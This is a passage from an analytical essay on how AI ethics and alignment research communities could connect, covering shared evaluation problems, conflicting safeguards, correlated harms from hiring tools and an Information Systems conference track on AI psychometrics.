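| Competition between developers | How public oversight could restrain a race | Different subjects, and perhaps money |

Evaluation looks like the easiest place to begin. About three-quarters of the 163 papers on each side discuss what it takes to support a safety claim, and both sides complain about tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. A shared standard would also help with the disagreement over evidence, if it covered interviews and audits as well as benchmarks.

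The practical case is strongest for research on conflicting safeguards, because there is already evidence of harm. That research could also extend well beyond dialect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that optimises for one could therefore make the other worse without noticing.

The opportunity for the two communities to connect over harms involving many systems is the least developed, with only six papers. Suppose most large employers bought hiring tools built on the same model. Each tool might look acceptable in its own audit, but an applicant whom the model misjudged could be rejected by all of them. FAccT researchers would see this as unfairness and alignment researchers as a correlated failure, so each group would have a reason to read the other's work.

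The two sides seem to differ more in tone than in subject when they write about competition between developers. Public oversight comes up in 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, but in almost none of the ethics papers that try to bridge the fields. The ethics researchers who care most about oversight may therefore be the least inclined to work with safety researchers.

All five openings would give researchers a better reason to cite each other, but none would change who reviews their papers or hires them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately concentrate on shared problems and leave joint doctoral programmes, shared review standards and neutral funding as open questions, so their openings would probably work best alongside the mixed review panels that Roytburg and Miller propose. Neither set of proposals does much about the difference in publication speed, which matters most for Information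 Systems.

### Possible exceptions in Information Systems

Neither set of recommendations mentions Information Systems, and the survey by Bo and colleagues didn't include it as a research area. The best signs of contact come from the discipline's own conferences. *Equitable and Inclusive Digital Systems in Society and Institutions Track* is a call for papers from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS), a long-running meeting that many Information Systems researchers attend. The track has one session on AI and digital discrimination and another on accessibility, justice and critical approaches to AI. Both invite work on auditing and accountability, which are central subjects at FAccT.

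A third session, on "AI psychometrics", comes closer to alignment research. It is about applying psychological tests to language models, and its call for papers includes bias and fairness. The call also lists several methods that alignment researchers use to examine and control models, including sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and steering vectors, which alter that activity to change the model's behaviour. Few other calls from the four communities are likely to include all of these topics in one session.

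A call for papers shows only what the organisers hope to receive, and the accepted papers might still cite mostly Information Systems work. The rewards and the pace of publishing haven't changed much. Authors from this track can get into journals such as *The DATA BASE for Advances in Information Systems* faster, but that journal isn't one of the discipline's eleven premier journals. Papers from the 2024 track appeared there only in November 2025. Once the psychometrics papers are published, their reference lists should show whether the authors learned these methods from alignment research or only from general machine learning.
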